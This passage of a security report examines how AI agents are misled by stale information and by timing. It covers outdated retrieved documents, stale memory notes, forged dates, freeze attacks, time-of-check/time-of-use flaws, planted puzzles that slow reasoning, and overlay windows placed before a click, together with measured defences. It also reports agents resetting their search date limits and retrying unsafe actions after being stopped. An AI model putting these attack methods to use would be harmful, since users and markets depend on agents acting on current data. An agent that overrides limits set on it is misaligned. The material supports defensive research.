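| Caching | A service reuses a stored result until its time runs out | Someone requests the old result just before the change, so the service stores it for as long as possible |
| Ranking | The old page has collected more links | Someone adds links to the old page |
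| Memory | Nothing prompts the agent to replace an old note | Someone words a correction so that the agent doesn't connect it with the note |

These delays add up. If a crawler visits once a week and a search service reuses results for a day, an agent can receive a page that is almost eight days out of date even when every system works as designed. An agent that opens the wholesaler's live page avoids the crawler, the index and the ranking, though the website may have its own cache. A note in memory usually has no time limit, so it can stay wrong for as long as the agent keeps it.

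### The United Airlines bankruptcy story

On 8 September 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes, because investors thought it had just filed for bankruptcy. The story they had seen was accurate when it was published in December 2002, but United had left bankruptcy in 2006.

The *South Florida Sun-Sentinel* had an archived copy of the article on its website. Early one Sunday morning, the site listed it among its most popular business stories. The newspaper's owner, Tribune, said that a single visit had put it there because so few people were reading at that hour. Google's crawler followed the new link. The only date on the page was that day's, printed at the top, so Google News presented the six-year-old story as new. On Monday, someone at an investment research firm found it in a search and posted a summary to Bloomberg's financial terminals,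 where traders saw it.

Nasdaq halted trading, and the shares recovered most of the loss after United denied the report, closing about 11% lower. Anyone who recognised the old story could have bought at $3 and sold for more than three times as much that afternoon.

Nobody seems to have planned the crash, and Google and Tribune blamed each other for it. But if Tribune's account is right, an attacker could have caused the same crash with one click at a quiet hour, without writing anything false.

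### One outdated document can replace a right answer

In 2008, people made the final mistakes. An AI system that retrieves an old page has to judge for itself whether the page still applies, and models are bad at this even when they already know the current answer.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals, cases where official advice or rules have changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule its 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies. They asked models each question alone, then again with a short statement of the old position. They called an answer "poisoned" only if the model was right without the statement and no longer right with it.

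On medical questions, a neutrally labelled old statement overturned 30% of the correct answers from a small version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, and 37% of those from a small version of Qwen, Alibaba's family. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the models were also told to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their own knowledge. A company that wants its assistant to answer from company documents might well give it a similar instruction.

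Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction, a Llama model about nine times the size lost 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of its correct software answers. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, lost 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The software and platform policy samples are too small to estimate reliably how common the problem is in those areas.

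When the researchers supplied current medical statements instead, the models followed them almost every time, including in 97 to 100% of the cases they had got wrong on their own. Retrieval is meant to correct such errors, but the models also followed many of the outdated statements.

Each "document" in this test gave only a year and a recommendation, without the surrounding text that might warn a reader, such as a notice that a guideline has been withdrawn. A full document could be easier to reject, or its detail could make it more convincing.

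### Why a date is not enough

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models use dates to decide if a document applies. They took 50 reversals with a known changeover date and showed models the same old evidence twice, once with the prompt's current date set before the change and once with it set after. A model that handled time correctly would change its answer in all 50 cases.

With dates alone, the larger Qwen model switched in 6 of 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 7. After the researchers stated when the old evidence had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on whether the information came in a sentence or a small table. The smaller models improved much less.

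The result makes sense, because a publication date shows only when somebody wrote a document. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026, and one from last spring may already have been replaced. If the model is told when the advice ended, it only has to make a simple comparison of dates.

Asking a model whether a document is outdated doesn't solve the problem either. The small Llama model labelled all 87 old medical statements as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it failed on 35 of 53 questions that it could answer correctly without the document.

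The researchers also tried to stop old documents before they reached the model. They re-sorted the search results with a re-ranker that gave equal weight to relevance and recency, plus a small bonus for text that mentioned replacing earlier advice. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. On legal questions, for example, GPT-4o's poisoning rate fell only from 70% to 61%. Without dates the re-ranker made little difference, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document.

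### What an attacker would need

No attacker planted the documents in these experiments. To exploit the same weakness, an attacker would need a question whose answer has changed, a genuine document that gives the old answer, and a way to show that document to an agent about to make a decision.

An attacker can easily find questions whose answers have changed and documents that give the old answers. Regulators, standards bodies and software projects announce their changes, and many keep old versions online. Getting an agent to retrieve the old version is harder, because the attacker has to outrank or hide the current one. An attacker could also republish the old page under a new date. The re-ranker's failure with wrong dates suggests that a preference for recent pages would then help the attacker.

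The attacker also has to gain something from the old answer. A supplier whose safety certificate has lapsed, for example, has an obvious reason to want purchasing agents to find the old certificate. If a health assistant repeats withdrawn advice, the patient may suffer, but it is hard to see who gains.

### When an agent's own memory is out of date

People rarely announce that something they said earlier no longer holds. A user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then ask months later how to recover from a broken leg. They don't mention cycling again, but the assistant shouldn't suggest biking to work the next week.

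*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 cases of this kind. The two conversations in each case are placed among unrelated ones, in a history up to the length of a novel, and followed by three prompts. For the cyclist, these would be a question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request for a maintenance plan for the bike they "ride every day", and a neutral request for this week's commuting plan.

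The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 15.7%. The wording of the question mattered. When both conversations were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly but only 30% of the time if the question assumed nothing had changed. GPT-5.4's scores were 35% and 2%.

Someone who can send messages to an agent could exploit its outdated notes. For instance, a supplier whose contract has ended could ask the agent to "send this month's order as usual". The message contains no false statement about the contract, but it assumes that the contract still exists, and an agent with an old note about it may send the order.

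Some of the cases are harder than the cycling one. In one example from the paper, a user mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot, and the assistant should infer that they no longer live in Portland. Plenty of people would miss that. The models also date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

Adding memory software made little difference. Five such systems, all running on the small model GPT-4o mini, scored between 5% and 18%, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. The best, LightMem, found the newer conversation for 77.5% of the direct and assumption-based questions, but it ranked the old conversation first more than 80% of the time. LightMem could have dealt with the conflict earlier, when it saved the new information. The old entry was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating.

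Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks, whenever it saves new information, which older entries that information overrides. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from questions that asked about the old situation or assumed it still held. On neutral requests, which are probably the most common in practice, the prototype scored only 32% and 43% on the two kinds of case.

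### Old versions do harm even in second place

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests an easier situation, in which the new fact is stated outright. It uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. A memory that stores both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" has two good matches for a question about Sagan's current team. Search by similarity of meaning does not favor the newer one, and it ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 facts in the final test.

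Sorting the top results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but it didn't reliably improve the answers. GLM-4.6 went from 61% correct to 68%, while a mid-sized Qwen model fell from 56% to 33%. Sorting moved the old versions lower in the results but didn't remove them.

To confirm that the lower results caused the errors, Murshed compared two memory designs that returned the same first result for every question. One had removed the old versions, and the other listed them underneath. Qwen answered 98% of questions correctly when the old versions were removed and 33% when they were listed. GLM-4.6 scored 98% and 68%. When Murshed showed the year beside each statement, the difference disappeared for Qwen and almost disappeared for GLM-4.6.

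Dates therefore worked well here, although they had barely helped in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. They probably helped Murshed's models because the models could see both versions and pick the later one. Ahmed's models saw only the old evidence and had nothing to compare its date with. If that is right, an attacker gains more by keeping the new version out of an agent's results than by adding another copy of the old one.

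A memory system can also overwrite the old version of a fact when the new one arrives, as long as it recognises that both describe the same fact. A common matching method put the current version first 86% of the time when both versions used a person's full name, but only 51% of the time when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. A company that announces bad news under a slightly different name might, intentionally or not, leave the earlier good news in an agent's memory.

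Graphiti, an existing memory product that marks facts as no longer valid, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts, but its default search didn't use the marks. That search returned the current version of a fact first 35% of the time, compared with 83% after Murshed changed it to use them. This part of the study covers only 150 facts, so the exact percentages matter less than the fault.

### Old notes with new dates

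If agents choose between versions by date, an attacker has a reason to change the date. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested this on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In half of the 300 scenarios, the prompt included a reliable current source and an old note that contradicted it, such as a calendar entry that put a meeting in Room B and a note that put it in Room A.

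An old note with no added persuasive details fooled only the smallest model, which followed it 19% of the time. The smallest model followed the note 63% of the time, and the largest every time, when it was given the strongest changes to make it look newer than the calendar entry and more convincing in other ways. Dating the note just one day after the calendar entry produced most of the effect of a later date. The larger models were better at reading the dates, which probably made them easier to mislead. An official-sounding source had much less influence.

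This behaviour seems reasonable, since a note dated after the calendar entry may mean that the meeting really has moved. The models' mistake was relying on the date. Aave's oracle failed in a similar way in March 2026, when an update put a recent date on an old exchange rate.

Labelling each item with its source and time raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, but the smallest reached only 79%. Removing the old item brought all four models to at least 95%. These models are all tiny by late-2026 standards, and each question offered just three choices, so the results are a poor guide to how leading models would behave.

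Deleting old entries can also remove facts that are still true. Murshed tested a method in which a model reviews the stored facts closest to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. When a smaller model did the reviewing, it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned, and for 13% of the facts tested, no version remained in the results. An attacker might exploit a method like this to erase a true memory by sending the agent something loosely related to it.

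### The first hours after an event

Search can also return old information because nobody has published anything newer. In the minutes after an event, most matching pages describe the world as it was before. Researchers call a topic with few reliable pages a "data void", and whoever publishes first can fill it.

In November 2017, a gunman killed worshippers at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Hardly anyone had written about the town or the gunman before, so searches returned little. Within hours, Google's results included posts with false claims about the gunman's politics. These claims were never true, but they reached so many people because accurate reports were slower to appear.

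AI assistants can also make the opposite mistake and insist that nothing has happened, as some did on the morning of Nicolás Maduro's capture. This can continue beyond the first day. In mid-2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers from four assistants. ChatGPT still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. About 20% of all the answers had major accuracy problems, including outdated information, though the test didn't focus on breaking news.

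Fact-checking is least useful in the first hours after an event. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 models documents that contained false or misleading information but no hidden instructions, and asked whether to include them in a summary for a user. Without protection, the models included between 62% and 98% of them. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 90% to 45% with a fact-check, 25% with a warning about the source, and 7% with both. Schlichtkrull notes that a fact-check may not exist when a claim first appears. Source warnings should help sooner because an established publisher already has a reputation, but a newly registered website does not.

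In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how much damage one false article can do when it is the first search result. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles and wrote 587 questions about them that models couldn't answer from training. In half the runs, they placed a detailed false article at the top of the agent's first search results.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents could use tools for up to 100 rounds, but GPT-5 hardly searched more when the sources disagreed, making about 6.6 calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable, though this comparison used a small sample from a single world.

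The experiment imitates breaking news poorly because true articles were plentiful in these worlds. Just after a real event, even an agent that searched further might find nothing to contradict the false article, so the risk could be greater than measured here. On the other hand, all six models came from OpenAI and are now at least a year old, and the researchers gave them no advice about checking sources.

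Attackers can succeed more often if they revise their forgeries in response to defences. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), a simulated attacker revised its forged documents between rounds as the search agents' defences changed. Its average success rate was 64 to 75%, depending on the round, compared with 21% and 56% for two attacks that stayed the same. These figures also count as successes the cases where the agent saw contradictory evidence and gave up without answering.

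The study used a closed test environment, so it doesn't show how quickly a real crawler and index would pick up revised pages. That delay could matter a lot in the first hours after an event. If revisions take a day to appear in search, a forger gets few chances to adapt, but an honest newspaper's corrections are delayed too.

### Freeze attacks

Security engineers have long known of the freeze attack, which withholds new information without adding anything false. A software updater downloads a list of the latest releases from a server, checks the publisher's digital signature on the list, and installs anything newer than what the computer already has. In a freeze attack, someone who controls the server or the connection keeps sending an old list. The publisher's signature on that list is genuine, so the updater accepts it and treats the computer as up to date.

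The attacker then waits for the publisher to fix a security flaw. Anyone can learn from the announcement where the flaw is, but the frozen computers never receive the fix.

In the related rollback attack, someone sends an updater an older list than one it has already accepted. The updater can detect this by storing the highest version number it has accepted. That check doesn't detect a freeze, because the version number never goes down. To detect a freeze, the updater needs a limit on how long a list remains valid, such as an expiry date inside the signed list.

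It may not be hard to get control of a suitable server. In 2008 the security researcher Justin Cappos and colleagues rented one under an invented company name and offered it to several Linux projects as a mirror, a server that passes on official copies of their software. The projects accepted it, and thousands of computers contacted it for updates, including government and military computers. The researchers did no harm, but they could have withheld security fixes from any computer that couldn't detect a freeze.

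An AI agent is in a similar position when it reads prices, policies or safety notices through an intermediary. Suppose a company's document store copies a supplier's notices every night. If the copying stops, the agent keeps reading the last set and sees no new notices, just as it would if the supplier had published none. An attacker who can interrupt the copying can therefore keep the agent relying on outdated notices without altering any documents.

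No published experiment seems to have tested a freeze attack on an AI agent. The date-limited search tests by Xian and colleagues come fairly close. The agent had to fill in missing words in summaries of scientific papers, some of which were about discoveries made after the search cutoff. In one case, the search covered only material from before 2008, and the paper was about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans that scientists first identified later. The agent found nothing useful, reasoned that the work was not yet known at that date, and fell back on its training.

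The date limit made little difference to GPT-4o's scores but affected the older GPT-3.5 more, so a capable model can partly make up for a frozen search tool. But this works only for facts the model learned in training, and an attacker would choose something more recent, such as last week's price rise or security warning. The agents also tended to reset the date limit themselves until the researchers told them not to, but in a real freeze they would have no such setting to change.

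## How can attackers use the delay between an agent's observation and its action?

An agent that opens a seller's live page avoids the outdated copies in search results and memory, but the page can still change while the agent decides what to do. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program acts on the result of a check after the thing it checked has changed.

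### The original flaw in file systems

Unix-style operating systems have long had this flaw. Suppose a program with administrator rights saves reports for ordinary users. It checks that a user may write to report.txt, then opens the file and writes to it. After the check but before the program opens the file, the user replaces report.txt with a link to the system's password file. The check was correct when the program made it, but the program now overwrites a file that the user has no right to change.

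The program relied on a file name, and the user could change which file it pointed to. Jiang and colleagues describe two main remedies. A program can open the file first and do everything else through that open connection, so later renaming has no effect. It can also ask the operating system to check and act in a single operation, which leaves no time for a swap.

### When the same click means something different

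A browser agent has a much longer gap between checking and acting, because a model has to reason in between. Jiang and colleagues define the flaw formally. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it and s_u the state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable when:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

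The two conditions are that the page has changed and that the same action now refers to a different target or value. A clock in the corner of the page meets only the first condition. The ticket case at the start of this report meets both, because the price attached to the same button had risen.

The definition fits an expired login code less neatly, because the code stops working without changing. Jiang and colleagues still count this as a form of the flaw.

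### Ten browser agents and fourteen tests

Jiang and colleagues tested ten popular open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. Two of the agents were sample programs from Anthropic and OpenAI. The pages they built changed on a fixed schedule, and each test had a clear rule for deciding whether the agent had failed.

| What changed | Built pages | Real websites | Agents that failed |
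|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up, a rotating advertisement, an advertisement that loads late | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price, a share price, the number of items left, an auction bid | Prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, a shared Google Sheet | 10 of 10 |
| Time limit | A one-time login code, a CAPTCHA puzzle | None | 10 of 10 |

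Seven agents failed all 14 tests. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout tests and failed the remaining nine.

The pages the researchers built are good evidence that the weakness is general, because it affected agents with quite different designs. The results from real websites are weaker evidence of danger, because nobody was attacking the agents there. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if the Apple share price it reported had just changed, and a person reading the price out over the phone would often fail the same test. The researchers also scored only whether the change misled the agent, and didn't measure any resulting harm.

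Attackers would gain different things from each kind of change. A layout change can send the agent to an advertisement or a subscription form, and a data change can make the user overpay. An expired code mostly stops the agent from finishing. If the agent always thinks for longer than the code lasts, it may retry until the site locks the account.

### Why clicking on elements helps only with layout

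Some agents click on a fixed position on the screen. If a pop-up appears there while the model is thinking, the click lands on the pop-up. Other agents give the browser the identifier of an element, such as a link, and the click goes to that element even if it has moved. If the element has disappeared, the action usually fails, which is much safer than clicking on something else.

This resembles the first file-system remedy, since the agent holds on to the thing itself instead of a label or position that may later point to something else. The benefit depends on how the agent acts, not just on whether it reads the page's structure. Midscene, one of the ten agents, read the structure but still clicked by position, and it failed every layout test.

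Naming the element to click doesn't help when a price changes after the agent reads it. The agent still clicks the correct buy button, but it decided to buy based on the old price, which appeared elsewhere on the page.

### Checking the page again before the click

Jiang and colleagues built a defence called pre-execution validation, which works as follows:

1. When the agent captures the page, the software starts two monitors that browsers already provide. One records changes to the page's elements, text and important settings, such as whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
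2. Both monitors keep running while the model plans. The software tries to leave out cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.
3. Immediately before the click, the software reads the record of changes.
4. If the record is empty, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the click and tells the user that the page has changed.

The researchers added this defence to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 tests ten times, counting a test as failed if any run went wrong. The agent failed every test without the defence and none with it. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Simply warning the model that pages may change made no measurable difference, because the model still planned from its earlier observation and could not see what happened afterwards.

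The software can't check and click in a single operation, so a gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the two. Before, the attacker had about ten seconds and could schedule a change at almost any point in that time. Now the change has to fall within the much shorter gap, and the attacker doesn't know when it will start.

In the study's simple model, planning time is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 15 seconds, so an attacker's best possible chance of hitting a 0.13-second gap is 0.13 ÷ 5, or 2.6%. In real trials, attacks succeeded 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed schedule and 3 times in 1,000 with a random one. These rates may be lower than the model's because planning times vary more than it assumes. At those rates, an attacker could still expect 20 or 30 successes if 10,000 such agents visited a site.

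The monitors also record only what happens on the page. If a shop sells its last item and the page still shows one left, the monitors record nothing and the agent still clicks. Detecting the sale would require a check on the shop's server.

### The cost of stopping for harmless changes

Advertisements refresh and counters tick on many ordinary pages, so an agent that stops for every change may rarely finish its task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but didn't measure it.

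In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied the delay between observation and action in agents that manage computer systems. In one of their 16 tasks, an agent has read that a dataset passed its quality checks and is about to publish it. Before it publishes, another program either adds a harmless audit note or marks the dataset as having failed. Both changes give the dataset's record a new version number, but only the second makes publishing unsafe.

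The researchers compared three rules, which a database applied at the moment it saved the agent's change. With no rule, 45.5% of the test cases ended in an unsafe change. All three rules prevented every unsafe change that the listed safety conditions covered, but they differed in other ways:

| Rule | Harmless changes that stopped the agent | Unlisted dangers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the system's overall change counter has moved | 100% | 3 of 5 |
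| Stop if this record has a new version number | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Stop if a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The 80% figure depends on how many of the harmless changes in the test touched the agent's own record, so it could be much lower or higher elsewhere. Under the third rule, the agent safely completed 74% of all cases, compared with 38% and 29% under the stricter rules, but someone had to think of every relevant condition in advance. For example, if a ticket buyer's software checked only that the price was still at most $600, it would miss a fare that had become non-refundable.

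The timing of the check also matters. The researchers tested software that reread the record and then saved its change as a separate step. When they timed the other program's change to fall between the two steps, the check worked no better than having none. When the other program's changes came at random, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe change. A last-second check therefore protects well against accidents, but its value against an attacker depends on whether the attacker can predict when it will happen.

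In one design, the database compared the record's version with a number that the model had copied into its request. In 43.7% of its requests, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the database accepted an unsafe change. The problem disappeared when the software recorded the number instead of the model.

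The models also often tried again after being stopped, even though no retry in this part of the test was safe. They retried 48% of the time when told only that the version had changed, and 1.6% of the time when told which condition had failed and the current value. These were small open models, and larger ones may do better.

### Three defences for agents that use several tools

The flaw also affects agents that never open a browser. An agent might read a settings file, judge it safe, and then run a program that loads it. Anyone who can replace the file between the agent's check and the program's launch controls what the program loads.

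Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took 66 tasks from an existing set of agent tests and labelled them by hand. The tasks involved banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In 56 of them, one step read something and a later step relied on it still being true. Lilienthal and Hong then tried three countermeasures on an agent that used GPT-4o.

The first defense rewrites the user's request. For example, "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes an instruction to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the reduction was small because the requests were already so specific that they left the agent little choice about which tools to use.

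The second is a monitor that looks for risky pairs of tools, such as one that reads a web page followed by one that changes it. GPT-4o had labelled the pairs in advance from descriptions of the tools. The monitor found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. It didn't consider the user's request, so it couldn't determine whether the second step depended on the first.

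The third defense replaces a risky pair of tools with one combined tool, so the model doesn't run between the two steps. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

Combined tools help less than those times suggest, because they remove the danger only if they can also check the fact that the agent's decision depended on. In one of the study's examples, an agent looks for the channel where Alice asked about her coffee mug, so that it can reply that the mug is in the meeting room. The combined tool fetches the list of channels again and immediately sends the reply, but the agent chose that reply after reading the messages in an earlier step. If Alice had since found the mug and deleted her question, the tool would still send the reply.

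With all three countermeasures in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. A run counted as vulnerable if the agent's sequence of tool calls left a gap that somebody could have used. Nobody attacked the agent, so these figures don't measure how often attacks succeed.

This share starts at 12%, although a hand count found 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 12% may count only the plans that the monitor recognised as vulnerable. The monitor caught 14% of vulnerable plans, which would be about 8 of the 55, and 8 out of 66 is 12%. If so, the improvement amounts to about three tasks, and most of the vulnerable runs were never counted. The much shorter gap between steps is a more convincing result than the change in the percentage.

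### Making a model think for longer

The longer the delay, the less precisely a seller has to time a price change. Attackers can lengthen the delay by giving the model a difficult problem. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are prone to long delays even without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they may reason at great length about a sum as simple as 2 + 3.

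In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in documents that models were using to answer unrelated questions. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens (word fragments) without a puzzle and 7,440 with one, roughly 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, the delay would grow from less than two seconds to more than a minute. Because the answer would still be correct, the user might blame a slow connection.

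Newer models weren't more resistant. Under attack, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 1,700 reasoning tokens and the much later Fable 5 about 3,900.

Reasoning also grew in commercial coding agents, in the worst cases to 4.3 times its normal length in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 times in Anthropic's Claude Code, and both still passed all their tests. Codex's reasoning grew from 186 tokens to 795, which might take only a few seconds. But its other output also nearly quadrupled, to about 9,900 tokens, so the total delay was probably much longer.

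*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured time directly, slowing down agents that shopped, handled email and operated a computer. The agents first had to visit a page that the attacker controlled, and what they read there also affected their later steps. Some took more than ten times as long as usual but were almost as accurate as before. An owner has little reason to suspect anything if a shopping agent still picks the right product.

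Attackers can also slow a model down with text on physical signs. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) added readable signs to road scenes and tested models of the kind that control robots. The strongest sign made a model take almost seven times as long to respond, and a physically printed sign made it take up to 4.7 times as long. Random text had almost no effect. A few extra seconds matter far more when a model is controlling a moving vehicle than when it is shopping.

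An attacker can also slow an agent without showing it anything, by overloading the shared servers that run its model. This resembles quote stuffing on a stock exchange. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that such an attack made the wait for the first token 20 to 280 times as long as earlier slowdown attacks did. It lengthened the time for each later token by 1.5 to 4 times.

These researchers were studying delay and cost, and they didn't change a price or a page while the model was reasoning. Combining a slowdown with such a change looks straightforward, but the slowdown studies don't show how much more often an attack would succeed. Most slowdowns rely on planted text, which defenders can look for. That may not help much yet, because none of the three commercial and open-source filters that Kumar and colleagues tried detected their puzzles.

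Pre-execution validation should remove much of the benefit of slowing an agent down, because the monitors run for as long as the model thinks and the 0.13-second gap comes after the thinking has finished. But a slower agent gives the page more time to change in harmless ways, so the software will cancel more clicks. On a busy page, an attacker might be able to stop the agent from ever finishing its task.

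### Commercial models operating a desktop

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) tested three commercial models that control a whole computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. With Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between screenshot and click averaged 6.5 seconds over ten tasks and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

In one attack, another program on the computer placed a window over a "Place Order" button after the agent took its screenshot. Claude's click landed on the attacker's window in all 45 trials, GPT-4o's in 58% and Qwen3.6-plus's in none. Qwen missed the window only because Xu had positioned it where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicked slightly lower. An invisible layer over the web page worked at least 91% of the time against all three models. Small notifications in a corner never captured a click.

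Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before each click and cancels the click if the screen has changed. It also checks for new windows. With Claude, it stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen and added less than 0.1 seconds per click. It caught almost none of the attacks that used an invisible layer, because the two screenshots were identical. A monitor inside the page, like the one Jiang and colleagues built, might detect some of those changes but can't detect other programs' windows, so a desktop agent would probably need both defences.

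Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. A real desktop with chat messages and video is also much busier than a test machine.

These attacks also assume that the attacker can already run a program on the user's computer. Such an attacker can often steal files directly, without waiting for an agent to click. The study is strong evidence that well-timed changes mislead commercial models, but weaker evidence that criminals would choose this method.

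*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a related flaw in early versions of Claude Code, which could run a project's code before the user had said whether they trusted the project. Anthropic has since fixed it. Here the action came before the check had finished, whereas in the ticket case the check was complete but out of date.

### Agents that trade

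Trading agents face prices that change faster than a model can process them. Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* These designs typically divide the work among several model-run roles, such as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. Each role that must finish before the system trades can add to the delay.

The cost of the delay depends on the type of order. An agent that buys or sells immediately gets the current price, so nobody can hold it to the old one, although its reason for trading may no longer apply. An agent that leaves a standing offer in the market is more exposed, because it can't withdraw the offer until it has finished thinking. For the $100 share in the earlier square-root example, an agent that thought for four minutes would lose about 8 cents a share on average.

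None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. If prices fell quickly, an agent built this way would keep its old orders in place until its next decision. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of that code includes a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. The code also lacks the part that sends orders to a market, so anyone who trades with these designs has to add it and could add limits at the same time.

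Wang and Saxena also simulated a market with 400 agents that traded as three real models had in their tests. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run. The headline was false rather than outdated, but the agents' slow decisions affected how the market fell, because every agent sold its whole holding within the same decision cycle. In a separate test without an attacker, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and loss limits that didn't depend on the model prevented both effects. *TradeTrap* (2025) also found large losses when someone corrupted trading agents' inputs, but it tested false data rather than delay.

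People already use such agents with real money. Wang and Saxena cite the brokerage Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. But they simulated their crash, and researchers built the pages used in the shopping and ticket tests. None of these studies documents a real customer who lost money because someone timed a change to happen while an agent was thinking.

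## How do markets reduce the advantage of being faster?

The winner of a race for an outdated quote is usually ahead by a few millionths of a second, so an exchange can change the result by briefly delaying some messages, which traders call a speed bump. An exchange can also collect orders for a moment and execute them together, so that it no longer matters which one arrived first.

### A delay for everyone

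The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order and cancellation by 350 microseconds. According to IEX, the messages travel through a coil of optical fibre. The coil was 38 miles long until 2024, when the exchange moved its data centre and lengthened the coil to keep the delay the same.

Delaying every order equally doesn't help a maker win a race. If the maker's cancellation and nine rival buy orders all arrive 350 microseconds later, they still arrive in the same sequence. In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) argue that delaying every order by a random amount could make things worse, because each extra copy of an order is another chance at a short wait.

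IEX's delay protects pegged orders, which have no fixed price. The exchange reprices them to follow the best price across the US exchanges. In an example from IEX, an investor has a pegged order to buy at the best bid, which is $10.00. The best bid elsewhere falls to $9.99, and a trader sends IEX an order to sell at $10.00. The coil delays that order by 350 microseconds, but price data from other exchanges reaches IEX without the delay, so IEX can lower the pegged order to $9.99 before the sell order arrives.

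IEX's speed bump does not delay price updates to pegged orders, which addresses the weakness of dark pools that borrow public prices and update them too slowly. It does little for anyone else. The SEC, the US markets regulator, noted in 2020 that the delay alone did not protect displayed orders or hidden orders at a fixed price. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) argues that, because of the exemption for pegged orders, the speed bump treats orders unequally in practice, despite its reputation for equal treatment.

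### Delaying only the takers

Other exchanges delay only the orders that would trade against an existing quote, and process cancellations without delay. Without the delay, a market maker with nine equally fast rivals would win one race in ten. If the exchange holds buy orders for three milliseconds, the maker wins every race in which its cancellation arrives no more than three milliseconds after the first buy order. Three milliseconds is nearly 40 times the average winning margin in the London races.

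Delaying takers' orders but not makers' cancellations doesn't help a maker who isn't watching the market. Takers still race each other for the quotes of makers who react too late, so speed keeps some of its value. Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe a laboratory experiment by Khapko and Zoican in which participants invested 20% less in fast technology when makers could cancel without delay. When the delay applied to everyone, their investment didn't change.

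### How Kraken's Maker Protection works

The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken introduced a delay of this kind, called Maker Protection, on 59 of its futures markets in September 2026 and added 112 more in October. Kraken left out ten of its most heavily traded contracts to avoid slowing active traders there. The delay is fixed for each market and can't exceed 100 milliseconds.

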